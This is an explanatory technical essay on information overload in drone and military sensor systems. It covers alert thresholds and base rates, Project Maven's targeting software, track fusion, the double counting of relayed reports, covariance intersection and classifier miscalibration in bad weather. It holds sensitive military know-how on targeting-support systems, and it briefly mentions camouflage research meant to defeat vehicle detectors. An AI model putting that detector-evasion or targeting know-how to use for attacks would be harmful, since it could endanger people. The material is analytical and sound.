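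Suppose an operator supervises twelve drones, each drone sends six alerts an hour, and each alert takes 30 seconds to check. Checking them all takes 36 minutes of every hour. If a better link and a faster processor doubled the number of alerts, checking them would take 72 minutes per hour, and the operator would fall further behind throughout the shift. Extra computing helps only if it merges or rejects more alerts than it adds.

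The Pentagon faced a version of this problem with Project Maven, which it founded in 2017 to bring AI to military intelligence. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told Congress that analysts at that time often spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). Maven's engineers expected that software could scan the feeds and alert analysts to anything of interest. Stanley called this "correct but insufficient", because analysts still had to turn between eight disconnected screens to make sense of an alert. Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, estimated that people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it.

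### Why more data can mean less understanding

Showing the operator less data often fails to solve overload, as Woods, Patterson and Roth (2002) explain in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* Some people treat overload as clutter and remove items from the display. Others treat it as too much work for the time available and automate part of the work. Woods and colleagues argue that the underlying difficulty is finding what is significant. An item's meaning depends on how it relates to other data and to what the person wants and expects, so its importance can change while the item stays the same.

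To an operator watching a road, a parked lorry is irrelevant for most of the day. It matters if a friendly patrol will pass it in ten minutes, or if its driver has just run away. Each new item may be connected to any the operator already has. Ten items form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so ten times the data can mean about a hundred times as many relationships to consider. An operator who tries to keep up with every item may have no time left to work out how they are related.

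The designers of a fixed filter have to decide in advance what will matter. A rule that hides any vehicle parked for over an hour makes the map easier to read, but it also hides a parked lorry when a patrol is approaching it. Breaking Defense's *Project Convergence*, a 2021 article on US Army experiments, gives the example of a missile defence radar that may discard low, slow contacts, including small drones, because its designers were looking for intercontinental missiles.

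Woods and colleagues note that people cope with a great deal of data in ordinary life. A person crossing a busy street doesn't inspect every object in turn, because perception groups the scene and makes an unexpected movement stand out. Woods and colleagues conclude that "organisation precedes selectivity", meaning that a display should arrange data by the relationships and contrasts that matter in the work before anyone selects from it. Their argument is theoretical, and it is harder to apply to 288 hours of video because software has to pick out objects before it can arrange them.

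In a small experiment, organising data without removing any reduced the time operators needed to check each drone. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, had five experienced military drone operators monitor the health of five simulated drones. At first the operators could open only one drone's form at a time and had to compare 13 health values with a paper checklist. Checking each drone took five minutes. The researchers then put all the forms on one screen and marked each value as intact, warning or fault. Checking time fell to two minutes per drone, and operators noticed most faults within about five seconds. Checking still took two minutes per drone when the researchers added five more.

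Finding the source of a fault, which had taken 13 minutes on average, did not get faster. The same five people used each version in turn, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The software could also look up the normal range of engine temperature for each stage of flight, but nobody can specify a comparable range for a lorry on a contested road.

### Processing on board or sending raw data

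A designer first has to choose where the detection software runs. If the drones send raw video, a ground station can use larger models, combine faint signals from several drones, and rerun the analysis to answer new questions, but this stops when the enemy jams the link. A drone that processes its own video can keep detecting objects without a connection and report them in short messages when it reconnects.

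The short message leaves out the evidence. If drone 4 transmits "missile launcher, 85%" and a position, the operator can't tell that the drone's camera was viewing a tarpaulin from the front. A still image and the viewing angle would show this and add little data to the message. The drone can also keep its full recording and send a clip on request. A day of video at 5 megabits a second takes 54 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card, but the recording is lost if the enemy shoots the drone down.

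Drone footage can also be processed near the front on computers outside the drone. Stanley's testimony describes plans for portable "data centers in a box", drawing up to one megawatt each, that would analyse footage in the theatre of war even when cut off from every network. They would reduce the load on the drone's processor and the long-distance link, but the drone would still have to send them its video.

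### Reporting everything or only changes

A drone that follows ten vehicles and reports on each one every second sends 36,000 reports an hour. If it reports only when a vehicle appears, stops, turns off, disappears or gets a new classification, it may send a few dozen, and for most traffic the operator loses nothing.

But when no reports arrive, the operator cannot tell whether the road is empty, the camera has failed or the link is jammed, so the drone needs to send a regular status message confirming that the camera works and has the road in view. The software can also miss gradual change. If it compares each position with the one before and ignores movements under five metres, a vehicle that creeps forward a metre at a time never triggers a report. Comparing each position with the last one *reported to the operator* solves this.

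An event that fails to happen is harder to report. Suppose a bus passes every morning at eight but doesn't come today, perhaps because the driver has heard about a bomb. No object has changed, so a change filter has nothing to send. The drone can report the missing bus only if its world model predicted that the bus would come.

### Where to set the alert threshold

Detection software gives each object a score and alerts the operator when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the drones observe 10,000 objects, of which 10 are of interest. If the software detects 90% of those 10 and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other 9,990, it produces 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of the alerts are real.

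The reason is that objects of interest are rare. If b is their share of all objects (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were of interest instead of 10, the same software would give 900 true alerts and 90 false ones, so 91% of its alerts would be real. A threshold that worked well at a busy front can therefore produce mostly false alarms on a quiet road.

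Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The rates in this table are invented, but the pattern holds generally. The last column is calculated at 30 seconds per alert.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Missed | Time to check all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.1% | 7 | 10 | 3 | 9 minutes |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 1 | 54 minutes |
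| Loose | 99% | 5% | 9.9 | 500 | 0.1 | 4 hours 15 minutes |

A standard rule from decision theory is to send an alert whenever the probability that the object is real exceeds

C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

where C_false is the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 50 times as much, the operator should get any alert with a probability above about 2%. The rule treats false alarms as separate, equally cheap events, though, and for a busy supervisor they aren't. Each one delays the next true alert, so the threshold should probably rise as the queue grows.

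The rule also requires a real probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. Suppose the developers of drone 4's software tuned its confidence figures on a test set in which half the vehicles were launchers. On that set, a score of 85% means odds of 85 to 15 that the vehicle is a launcher. On a road where one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.6%. An operator who believed the "85% launcher" on the display would overestimate the probability by a factor of about 150, even though the software was working as tested.

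Detections are rare in actual drone video as well. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, reports that a tool called Vezha scans roughly 50,000 video streams and helps detect thousands of potential targets a month. Even 10,000 potential targets a month would average one for every five streams.

### Letting machines exchange data first

The US Army's solution to the large number of alerts was to have the machines share data with each other before showing any to a person. Doug Matty, who directed the Army's AI task force, described this to Breaking Defense in 2021 as an "AI COP", after the common operating picture that commanders share. The software collects reports from several sensors, matches them, sends other sensors to check, and calculates how likely a contact is to be real. A radar return, a heat source and an image of a tank at the same spot are stronger evidence together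 than any one of them alone.

Checking alerts with a second sensor can remove most of the false ones. If another sensor with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate examines the 109 objects that triggered alerts, and its errors are unrelated to the first sensor's, about 8 true alerts and 1 false one remain. The second sensor also misses nearly one real target that the first had detected. However, if a load of pipes looks like a launcher to both sensors, the false alert remains and appears to be confirmed.

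The software then estimates how surprising each report is. Information theory measures the surprise of an event with probability p as

log₂(1/p) bits

so an event that happens half the time carries 1 bit and a one-in-a-thousand event about 10. Matty's team wanted surprising reports to reach a person even on ambiguous evidence. The article's example is a possible enemy commando team just over the hill from headquarters.

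Surprising reports are often unreliable, because they concern rare objects, and the low base rate of those objects makes most alerts about them false. A filter that passes only high-confidence reports would drop reports of real commandos, while one that favors surprising reports would pass many in which goats had been mistaken for commandos. If another drone is available, sending it to look is sensible because it uses a machine's time instead of the operator's. Otherwise, the operator needs to see that the report is unconfirmed.

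Matty reported that the Army's experiments had gone well. He argued that keeping a person in the loop was "not a huge time sink" and even sped up the mission, because the system withheld false detections and most of the video. He was describing his own programme and gave no figures for what the system had wrongly withheld.

### What the operator never sees

The operator can question a wrong label because it appears on the display, but an object that the software filters out never appears there. In the base-rate example, the operator can check all 109 alerts and reject every false one without seeing any sign that a tenth object exists.

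Operators notice false alarms and complain about them, but they can't complain about objects they never saw. A team that sets the filter's threshold by operator feedback will therefore tend to raise it, and the display will seem to improve as the filter hides more.

One remedy is to have someone check a random sample of rejected items. The middle threshold rejects about 9,891 objects, one of which matters. Checking 1% of them nearly doubles the number of items to review and has a 1% chance of finding the missed object. At that rate, a reviewer would need to check about 30,000 rejected items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, which would take roughly 250 hours at 30 seconds per item. Random sampling is therefore nearly useless for finding a particular missed target during a mission, but it can measure the miss rate over months if someone other than the operator does the checking.

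Targeted checks take less work. Reviewers can look first at objects that scored just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be more common. They can also run recordings of known launchers through the system and count how many it misses. A hundred such tests give a usable estimate of the miss rate in an afternoon, though only for launchers like those in the recordings.

Access to the raw data is a good way to check an alert. An operator who can open drone 4's video will see the tarpaulin and may correct the label. Access helps much less with missed objects, because the operator needs a reason to open a particular feed at a particular minute. That reason often comes from outside the system, as when a patrol radios that it has seen something the display doesn't show. Those occasions alone probably justify storing the raw data, but a designer shouldn't count on access to protect against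 misses in general.

### Project Maven in 2026

Maven now refers to a whole programme of military AI. Its best-known product, Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, brings sensor data, maps and weapons information into one display. According to CSIS, the system's computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite images or drone video and mark them with a yellow box. A person then reviews the label, compares the distance, time and fuel for each aircraft or weapon that could strike, and can order the strike from the same screen.

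Finding the objects remains difficult. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that a traveller's face fills about 80% of the picture at an airport passport camera, whereas the objects his analysts look for fill a tiny fraction of their images. Automatic target recognition in the 1980s and 1990s was also sensitive to weather, light and terrain, according to SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report on automating imagery analysis. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes current models as highly accurate but gives no accuracy rate.

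The Maven Smart System has nevertheless spread quickly, from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, Harper reports. Vincent reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that Marine Corps units at every level have been able to get accounts for their personnel since 1 October. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the system become a program of record, which gives it a permanent place in the budget. The office in charge of it has been called the Super Intelligence Office since November, according to Newsroom America.

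Most published results concern speed and volume. NGA's analysts went through 40% more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision, Whitworth said in Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as the cell of more than 2,000 used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During this year's war with Iran, Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

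These figures show that the platform removes much of the work of gathering data. They don't measure how many detections were false or how many objects the models missed, and a targeting cell could get faster while both kinds of error increased. CSIS states that the system speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the figures it gives measure speed.

Language models are adding another layer of selection. Sean Batir, a former technology chief of Maven at NGA, said they can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. The user then reads a summary of detections that other software has already picked out of the video, and will not see an object that either stage leaves out. According to 3DTested, Whitworth had also planned for Maven to start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. No analyst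 would check that intelligence before commanders received it.

### Pilots and Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Filtering sensor data is hardest when the operator has another demanding job at the same time. The US Air Force plans to have fighter pilots direct Collaborative Combat Aircraft from the cockpit, starting with F-22 pilots. It has ordered two designs into production, the FQ-42 Vengeance and the FQ-44 Fury, and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032. It is still unclear how many aircraft each pilot will direct, and past proposals range from three to eight (Trevithick, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, 2026).

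Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned on 1 December 2026 that the service could "risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". His concern was that the pilot's attention would become the bottleneck as the Air Force builds the links and software. If a pilot can spare ten seconds a minute for the drones, increasing their number from three to eight cuts the time for each from about 3.3 seconds to 1.25.

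Cropsey wants the pilot's decisions to be simple and largely intuitive. His model is the mobile phone, a complex device that anyone can use by touching it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a phone's user usually knows what they want from it and mistakes do little harm. To give a pilot one simple choice about where to shoot, software has to discard nearly everything the drones sense, and the pilot has no time to open a raw feed or look through rejected contacts.

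Somebody else therefore has to check the filter, mostly before the flight. Cropsey also argued for making the errors in simulation first, which seems the most useful part of his advice. There the designers know the ground truth, so they can count the targets that the filter hid from the pilot.

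## Checking the picture that the machines build

An object that gets through the filter appears on the operator's map as a labeled symbol, such as "missile launcher, 88%". Software produces that symbol in several steps, and a mistake in one step carries over into the next, but the operator sees only the result. Knowing the steps helps because different mistakes show up differently on the display, and some don't show up at all.

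Engineers usually sort the steps by the JDL levels. A data fusion group under the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence body, drew these up in the late 1980s. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of the JDL Model*, describe a revised version:

- level 0 covers patterns in a signal, such as a vehicle-shaped patch in an image
- level 1 covers individual objects, including their position, speed and type
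- level 2 covers relationships, such as which vehicles form a convoy
- level 3 covers likely courses of action and their outcomes
- level 4 covers the system's own condition, such as whether its sensors are aligned

The levels need not be processed in numerical order, and Steinberg and colleagues do not claim much authority for the scheme ("We made it up"). The scheme is still a useful reminder that a wrong conclusion at level 3 may have started with a few pixels at level 0.

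### From a patch of pixels to a track

Drone 4 starts with video, and its software marks each patch of the image that probably shows a vehicle. The software can mark the cab and the load of a long truck separately, so it may already count one vehicle as two.

The software turns the patch into a position by combining the camera's direction, the drone's position and height, and a map of the terrain. An error in any of these shifts the vehicle on the map, and a shallow line of sight increases the error in distance. If a drone 1 km from the vehicle looks down at 11.5 degrees with a pointing error of 0.6 degrees, the mapped position is off by about 10 metres sideways but about 50 metres in distance.

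Drone 4 is looking along the road, so its estimate of the vehicle's position is least accurate in that direction. Suppose it puts the vehicle 430 metres past a bridge, with a standard deviation of 20 metres. About two-thirds of such estimates fall within 20 metres of the true position.

The software then has to match this detection to an existing track or start a new one. A common test divides the gap between the detection and the track's predicted position by their combined uncertainty:

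d = |z − x| / √(σz² + σx²)

where z is the detected position, x the predicted one, and σz and σx their standard deviations. A tracker might accept a match up to d = 3. Drone 2 has watched the truck from the side, and its track predicts that the truck is now at 400 metres, give or take 10. The gap is 30 metres and the combined uncertainty 22, so d is 1.3 and the match is plausible.

But suppose a bus is driving 40 metres ahead of the truck, and its track predicts 440 metres, also give or take 10. For the bus, d is only 0.4. Software that picks the closest match will attach drone 4's detection, along with the launcher label, to the bus.

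Air traffic control has the same difficulty with aircraft that fly close together. Blom and colleagues (2023) describe ARTAS, a tracking system that controllers use in 43 Eurocontrol member states. Its developers replaced the original matching method, which could let two tracks merge, with one that processes neighbouring tracks jointly. Aircraft in controlled airspace keep their distance and mostly identify themselves, but trucks on a contested road do not.

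### Combining position estimates from two drones

Suppose the software makes the right match. It now has two estimates of the truck's position, and if their errors are independent, the best combination weights each by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

x = σ² (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²)

Drone 2's estimate is 400 metres with a variance of 100, and drone 4's is 430 metres with a variance of 400. For the combined estimate, 1/σ² is 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.0125, so the variance is 80. The combined position is 80 × (4 + 1.075) = 406 metres, with drone 2's estimate getting 80% of the weight. Including drone 4's less precise estimate reduces the standard deviation from 10 metres, for drone 2 alone, to about 9 metres.

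Suppose drone 4 never measured the position, but received drone 2's estimate over the network and sent it on as its own. The formula combines 400 metres with 400 metres and halves the variance, so the track's stated accuracy is 7 metres instead of 10, without any new observation of the truck.

The damage grows if the drones keep exchanging estimates. In *State Estimation*, Li (2026) works through an example in which two estimators start from the same data and take turns sending each other their latest result. Each message lowers the stated variance, first to a half of the original, then to a third, a fifth, an eighth and a thirteenth. Li compares the process to the way a rumour becomes "true" in society. If the original estimate was good to 10 metres, the track's stated accuracy is 2.8 metres after five messages and 0.8 metres after ten.

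An overconfident track is also hard to correct. If drone 2 measures the target's position again, accurate to 10 metres, the formula gives the new measurement less than 1% of the weight, because the track's stated accuracy is already 0.8 metres. Li points out that an estimate with far too much uncertainty can still improve as data arrive.

Overstated accuracy can also cause matching errors. Suppose a more precise sensor now locates the truck to within 2 metres. Given the track's stated accuracy, the test accepts a match only if the gap between the two positions is below about 6.5 metres. If the track is really 10 metres out, the software rejects the match and starts a second track for the same truck.

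*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a 2026 textbook, lists situations in which software usually doesn't know how much two estimates depend on each other, including combining finished tracks from separate vehicles, working in a decentralised network, and reusing an earlier map. A team of drones that load the same map and trade tracks over changing links faces all three at once.

### Covariance intersection

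If the software knows what two estimates have in common, it can subtract the shared part so that it counts once:

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² − 1/σ₀²

where σ₀² is the variance of the shared estimate. Suppose two drones each claim 10 metres, and both built on an earlier fix that was good to 14. Treating them as independent gives 7.1 metres, and the corrected formula gives 8.2. The method needs a record of what each drone received and from whom, and such records are difficult to maintain when links come and go.

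Covariance intersection works without that record. Chong, Govaers and Koch (2023), in *Distributed Estimation*, trace it to map building, where software would have to model the dependence between thousands of variables. For a single coordinate the method is

1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²

x = σ² (ω·x₁/σ₁² + (1 − ω)·x₂/σ₂²)

where ω is a number between 0 and 1 that the software picks to make the resulting variance as small as possible. Because the two weights add up to 1, repeated evidence cannot count twice. If both estimates have a variance of 100, the result is 100 whatever the value of ω. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the same example with variances of 1, and notes that the method correctly refuses to claim a gain in precision.

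Along a single line, the method keeps the better estimate. For drones 2 and 4, it would return drone 2's estimate of 400 metres, give or take 10, and ignore drone 4's.

Covariance intersection helps more on a two-dimensional map. Suppose two drones look at the truck from directions at right angles, and each is accurate to 10 metres sideways and 50 in distance, so each is most accurate in the direction where the other is least accurate. Covariance intersection gives an accuracy of about 14 metres in both directions, far better than either drone's 50. If the errors were independent, the ordinary formula would correctly give 10 metres.

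The extra 4 metres come from not knowing how the estimates are related. They matter little for deciding which drone should follow the truck, but could matter a great deal for aiming a weapon at it. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* gives this extra distance as a reason to measure the dependence between the estimates where possible.

*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains that the method's guarantee also depends on neither input understating its own error. Covariance intersection prevents new overconfidence but can't correct overconfidence already in the inputs. If a false navigation signal shifts every drone's estimated position by 50 metres and each drone still reports an error of 10 metres, the combined position will be wrong and its stated error will also be 10 metres.

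Chong and colleagues complain that after 25 years of progress there is still little guidance on which algorithm suits which problem. A sensible default is probably to subtract shared information where records of it exist and to use covariance intersection everywhere else.

### Three reports that the truck is a launcher

The same mistake can occur with labels, and it can be worse there because somebody may decide whether to shoot based on a label. Suppose intelligence indicates that a launcher is in the area, and a truck with a long covered load has a 10% chance of being one, or odds of 1 to 9. If the classifier reports "launcher" for 80% of launchers and 20% of similar trucks that are not launchers, each independent "launcher" report multiplies those odds by 4.

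| Independent "launcher" reports | Odds | Probability of a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 88% |

Three reports can easily come from one camera. Drone 4 labels the truck "launcher" and sends the track to drone 5, which can't see the truck. Drone 5 adds the labeled track to its own world model and passes it on, and the software that coordinates the group does the same. The ground station receives "launcher" from drone 4, drone 5 and the group model, treats these as three separate readings, and computes an 88% probability that the truck is a launcher. The correct probability is still 31%, because all three reports come from a single camera reading.

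Reports often fall somewhere between copies and independent readings. For example, three drones may each have their own camera but run the same classifier and see the same tarpaulin from the front. Suppose there is an even chance that their reports amount to a single reading, and otherwise they are independent. All three drones would then report "launcher" for 65.6% of launchers and 10.4% of trucks, a ratio of about 6.3 to 1, and the probability that the object is a launcher would be 41%. That is much closer to the 31% for a single report than to the 88% for three independent ones. Even a moderate suspicion that reports share a cause should therefore remove most of the confidence that the additional reports seem to add.

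Double counting can also make a weaker report outweigh better evidence. Suppose drone 2's side view shows pipes, which favours the truck reading by 9 to 1. Combined with one launcher report, this view lowers the probability of a launcher to 5%. Counting that same report three times raises the probability to 44%, so the operator sees an open question when the evidence strongly favours a truck.

Covariance intersection also has a version for labels. The software can give the reports weights that add up to 1, so that three reports of 4 to 1 still count as 4 to 1. The result is 31% whether or not the reports are copies. This avoids counting the same evidence more than once, but it wastes two good reports if the drones looked separately.

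The last step is to infer what the vehicle is for and what it will do. In *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, Steinberg places scene understanding and the analysis of forces at level 2, and threat assessment at level 3. Suppose half of all launchers that leave the main road do so to fire, and the truck turns off. If the software is 88% confident that the truck is a launcher, it puts the chance of an imminent launch at 44%, but at 31% confidence the chance would be about 15%. The operator may see only the launch warning, which is two inferences away from the sighting of the tarpaulin.

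Steinberg and colleagues note that a situation can also provide context for identifying the objects in it. This context is often helpful, but it can lead the software to count the same evidence twice. For example, the software might classify two cars near the supposed launcher as its escort. If it then uses the escort as evidence for the launcher, it counts drone 4's single reading twice.

### How the errors look on a display

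| Error | What has happened | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate track | The software failed to match a detection to the track of the same vehicle | Two symbols close together that move in parallel, sometimes with different labels |
| Swapped identities | Two vehicles came close and the tracks changed places | Two smooth tracks, with each label now on the wrong vehicle |
| Stale track | No sensor has seen the vehicle for some time | A symbol that stands still, or glides on at constant speed, perhaps straight through a bend |
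| Diverged maps | Vehicles updated their maps separately after a link dropped | The same wall or vehicle in two places, or symbols that jump when the link returns |
| Confident label on an unfamiliar object | The classifier chose the nearest category it had | An ordinary label with a high percentage |
| Deliberate deception | The enemy used a decoy, camouflage or false navigation signals | A convincing track of a decoy, a missing or mislabelled vehicle, or all of one drone's tracks shifted together |

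A duplicate track is fairly easy to notice when traffic is light, but in a dense convoy it makes the enemy look stronger. A swap is harder to notice because both tracks still look normal afterwards. The best clue is a change in a property that should stay constant. If the "launcher" was 14 metres long before the junction and is 9 metres long after it, the labels have probably been swapped.

Stale tracks quickly become useless. Drone 5 last saw the truck four minutes ago, when it was travelling at about 40 km/h. If the speed estimate has a standard deviation of 3 metres a second, the uncertainty in the truck's position has grown from 10 metres to about 720, so a crisp symbol at the estimated position gives the operator almost no useful information. The truck may also have stopped or turned off, which the calculation ignores.

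Deception is the hardest of these to catch by combining more data. Three drones with separate cameras, looking at a good decoy from three sides, will all report a launcher. None of the reports is copied from another, but all three are wrong for the same reason, which is that the decoy was built to look like a launcher. The 4 to 1 figure came from tests on trucks and launchers and doesn't apply to decoys.

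Camouflage can make a detector mislabel a vehicle as well as miss it. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) assembled 303 web photographs of military vehicles under branches, netting or multi-spectral covers. Most were taken close up from the ground, and the vehicles generally stayed clearly visible. The difficulty was telling similar types apart. The same covers would presumably hide some vehicles completely from a drone at two kilometres. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses image-editing software to generate camouflage that is meant to defeat detectors and that blends a vehicle into its surroundings but keeps its shape.

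### Confidence in bad weather and on unfamiliar ground

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the labels it assigns with 80% confidence are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors, notes that detectors often become miscalibrated when conditions differ from those in training, and that they can be either overconfident or underconfident. Recent measurements on overhead images mostly found overconfidence.

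Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image-recognition models on four collections of satellite and aerial scenes. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. The table gives average accuracy.

| Condition | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |
| Cloud | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |

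On clean images, average accuracy was 84%, and confidence differed from accuracy by only about 4 percentage points. Under the heaviest cloud, the difference was between 32 and 82 points, depending on the model, and nearly every model was overconfident. Accuracy collapses when cloud covers the whole picture, as a person's would, but a person would admit that they could not see anything.

The usual repairs did not work. One is to rescale a model's confidence using test images. Lehmann and colleagues used clean images for this, because a real team would seldom have labelled images of the weather it was about to face. For models trained on overhead imagery, rescaling moved the average error in confidence under level 3 cloud from 40.0 points to 40.3. Another method roughly halved the error in heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. Setting aside the 10% of images with the lowest confidence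 helped less as conditions worsened, and eventually did not help at all. A system that sends the operator only the labels the software doubts could therefore fail in the weather where it is needed.

The models' calibration ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud, so a good record on clean images did not help to pick a model either. Models trained on overhead images were more overconfident than models trained on ordinary photographs.

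The study's relevance to military use is limited because the cloud and noise were synthetic, the task was to classify whole scenes rather than vehicles, and the researchers trained only the final layer of each model. Vehicles seem unlikely to be easier to classify, though, since they fill less of the picture.

*Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) compared several methods that combine cameras with radar, which sees through cloud. It found that they tended to be overconfident in the cloudy parts of the image, although its own method stayed close to calibrated. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), which reviews detectors for road vehicles, recalibration can correct a detector's confidence in fog, but the detector still locates objects less accurately. The same review finds that changed conditions do harm mainly by causing detectors to miss objects, and an operator can't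 tell from the percentages on the display that an object has been missed.

The published evidence is thinner for military vehicles. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used an off-the-shelf model to sort 289 vehicle images into broad classes, such as military truck or self-propelled artillery. The images came from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model classified 81% of the vehicles correctly in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third, and the researchers attributed the difference to video quality. They weren't trying to build the best possible classifier, and a model trained for the task might do much better. Still, anyone who had tested the off-the-shelf model only on the first and third videos would have expected over 80% accuracy on the second.

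A classifier of radar images can score well for the wrong reason. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle. It was right 96.8% of the time on new images from the training locations, and 22.8% of the time on images from other locations. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained the network on the background alone, it still scored 75.6% at the training locations, so much of what it had learned was, in effect, which vehicle had stood on which patch of ground.

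The viewing angle mattered nearly as much. At the angles in the training data, accuracy was between 83% and 89%. It averaged 57% when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. A drone that climbs to avoid ground fire changes this angle and may leave the range in which its classifier works.

Shaya's last result concerns incomplete libraries. When no vehicle type had training images at the steepest angle, the network identified 22.4% of vehicles seen from there. When most types had such images, accuracy on the few that still lacked them fell to 9.0%, and the network labeled most of those vehicles as types that did have them. It could mislabel a new enemy vehicle in the same way, and the wrong label may look more plausible the better the rest of the library is. Shaya didn't measure how confident the network was in these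 labels.

A buyer should therefore ask under what conditions a confidence figure was tested. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) finds that methods that rely on the original data overestimate accuracy in a new setting, and proposes estimating accuracy from unlabelled images of that setting. Lehmann and colleagues suggest a separate detector that identifies unfamiliar input from activity inside the network rather than from the network's stated confidence, but they have not shown that this restores calibration.

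### Maps that drift apart when the link drops

Vehicles building a shared map have to recognise when two of them have seen the same place, so that the software can join their maps there. To do this they must exchange data, but field networks can carry little of it. *riMESA* (2026) presents a method for shared mapping and assumes that network links have limited bandwidth, change over time and often fail.

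*Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments* (Lajoie, Soma and colleagues, 2026) reports field measurements of such links. Three people remotely drove three ground robots around the Canadian Space Agency's imitation Mars terrain. While connected, each pair of robots could exchange about 5 to 20 megabits a second, with delays of 100 to 400 milliseconds. They tended to lose contact at around 40 metres. The team deliberately kept the standard antennas. Better ones would have reached across the whole site, but an enemy jammer could easily reduce a military link to this level.

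The robots needed to exchange more data as the mission went on. At first their maps were small and hardly overlapped, so there was little to compare. As the overlap grew, there were more places to check against each other, and checking them all would eventually have required more data than the network could carry. Shared mapping can therefore work well in a short demonstration but break down an hour into a real mission.

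Lajoie and colleagues computed the joint map afterwards from the full recordings. Its positions were still off by 3.74 metres on average, so poor communication links could not have caused that error. Rough ground probably caused some of it, since the two tracked robots vibrated more than the wheeled one and their own position estimates were worse.

Some of the matches were false. In one case the software found 381 matching points between laser scans of two places 17 metres apart, because flat ground with few landmarks looks much the same everywhere. Stricter thresholds removed false matches but also many true ones. A false match is more harmful than a missing one, since it can distort both maps by aligning them at a place the robots did not both visit. The same mistake would be likely on long stretches of road between similar fields.

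An operator may get no warning that a link is about to fail, because the link may run at full speed until it stops. *COSMO-Bench* (2025) analysed data from a three-robot experiment on similar terrain and found that distance reduced the chance of a connection but not its speed.

After a robot loses contact, the operator's map is out of date by an unknown amount. In *MoRoCo* (2025), a system for several operators and many robots, the robots merge maps only when they are in contact, and its developers record how long each explored area takes to reach the operator. A blank area on the operator's map may be one that a robot searched ten minutes ago. A robot may also be silent on purpose. *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (2026) proposes scheduled windows in which each robot estimates how much effort it would take to reconnect, and tries only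 if the effort is low. An operator who doesn't know about that rule could think a robot is lost when it is still working.

### Source, age, independence and disagreement

An operator with a minute to spare can't retrace all these steps, but four questions cover most of the errors.

**Which sensor produced this, and under what conditions?** Drone 4's camera captured the supposed launcher from the front at two kilometres, which is reason enough to doubt the label. A reviewer can also compare the angle, weather and terrain with those in the classifier's test data.

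The display needs to show when a sensor last saw the object. The time of the last message is no substitute, because a relayed track can get a new time stamp at every stop. The original sighting time may be lost as the track data is passed along. Jagarlamudi and colleagues found that most of the advanced central platforms for sharing such data do not deliver measures of its timeliness and accuracy with it. Designers have to ask for both at the start, since nobody can reconstruct them during a mission.

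Three reports from one camera count as one observation. If every report carries an identifier for the original observation, software can count the observations and discard the repeats. Separate observations can still all be wrong because they depend on the same classifier or map, or show the same decoy. Software can't find these shared causes, so a person should also ask what single mistake would make all the reports wrong. A second look helps most if it differs from the first, such as a side view or a heat image instead of another picture from the front.

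Reviewers can test the picture more thoroughly by replaying the recorded data with one source removed. If the probability of a launcher falls from 88% to 10% without drone 4's camera, the estimate depended almost entirely on that camera. Reviewers can also drive vehicles with known positions through the area and compare those positions with the software's tracks. If the software gives a track an uncertainty of 9 metres, about two-thirds of the track's errors should be under 9 metres. If only a quarter are, the software is probably counting some evidence twice or has missed a bias that several sources share.

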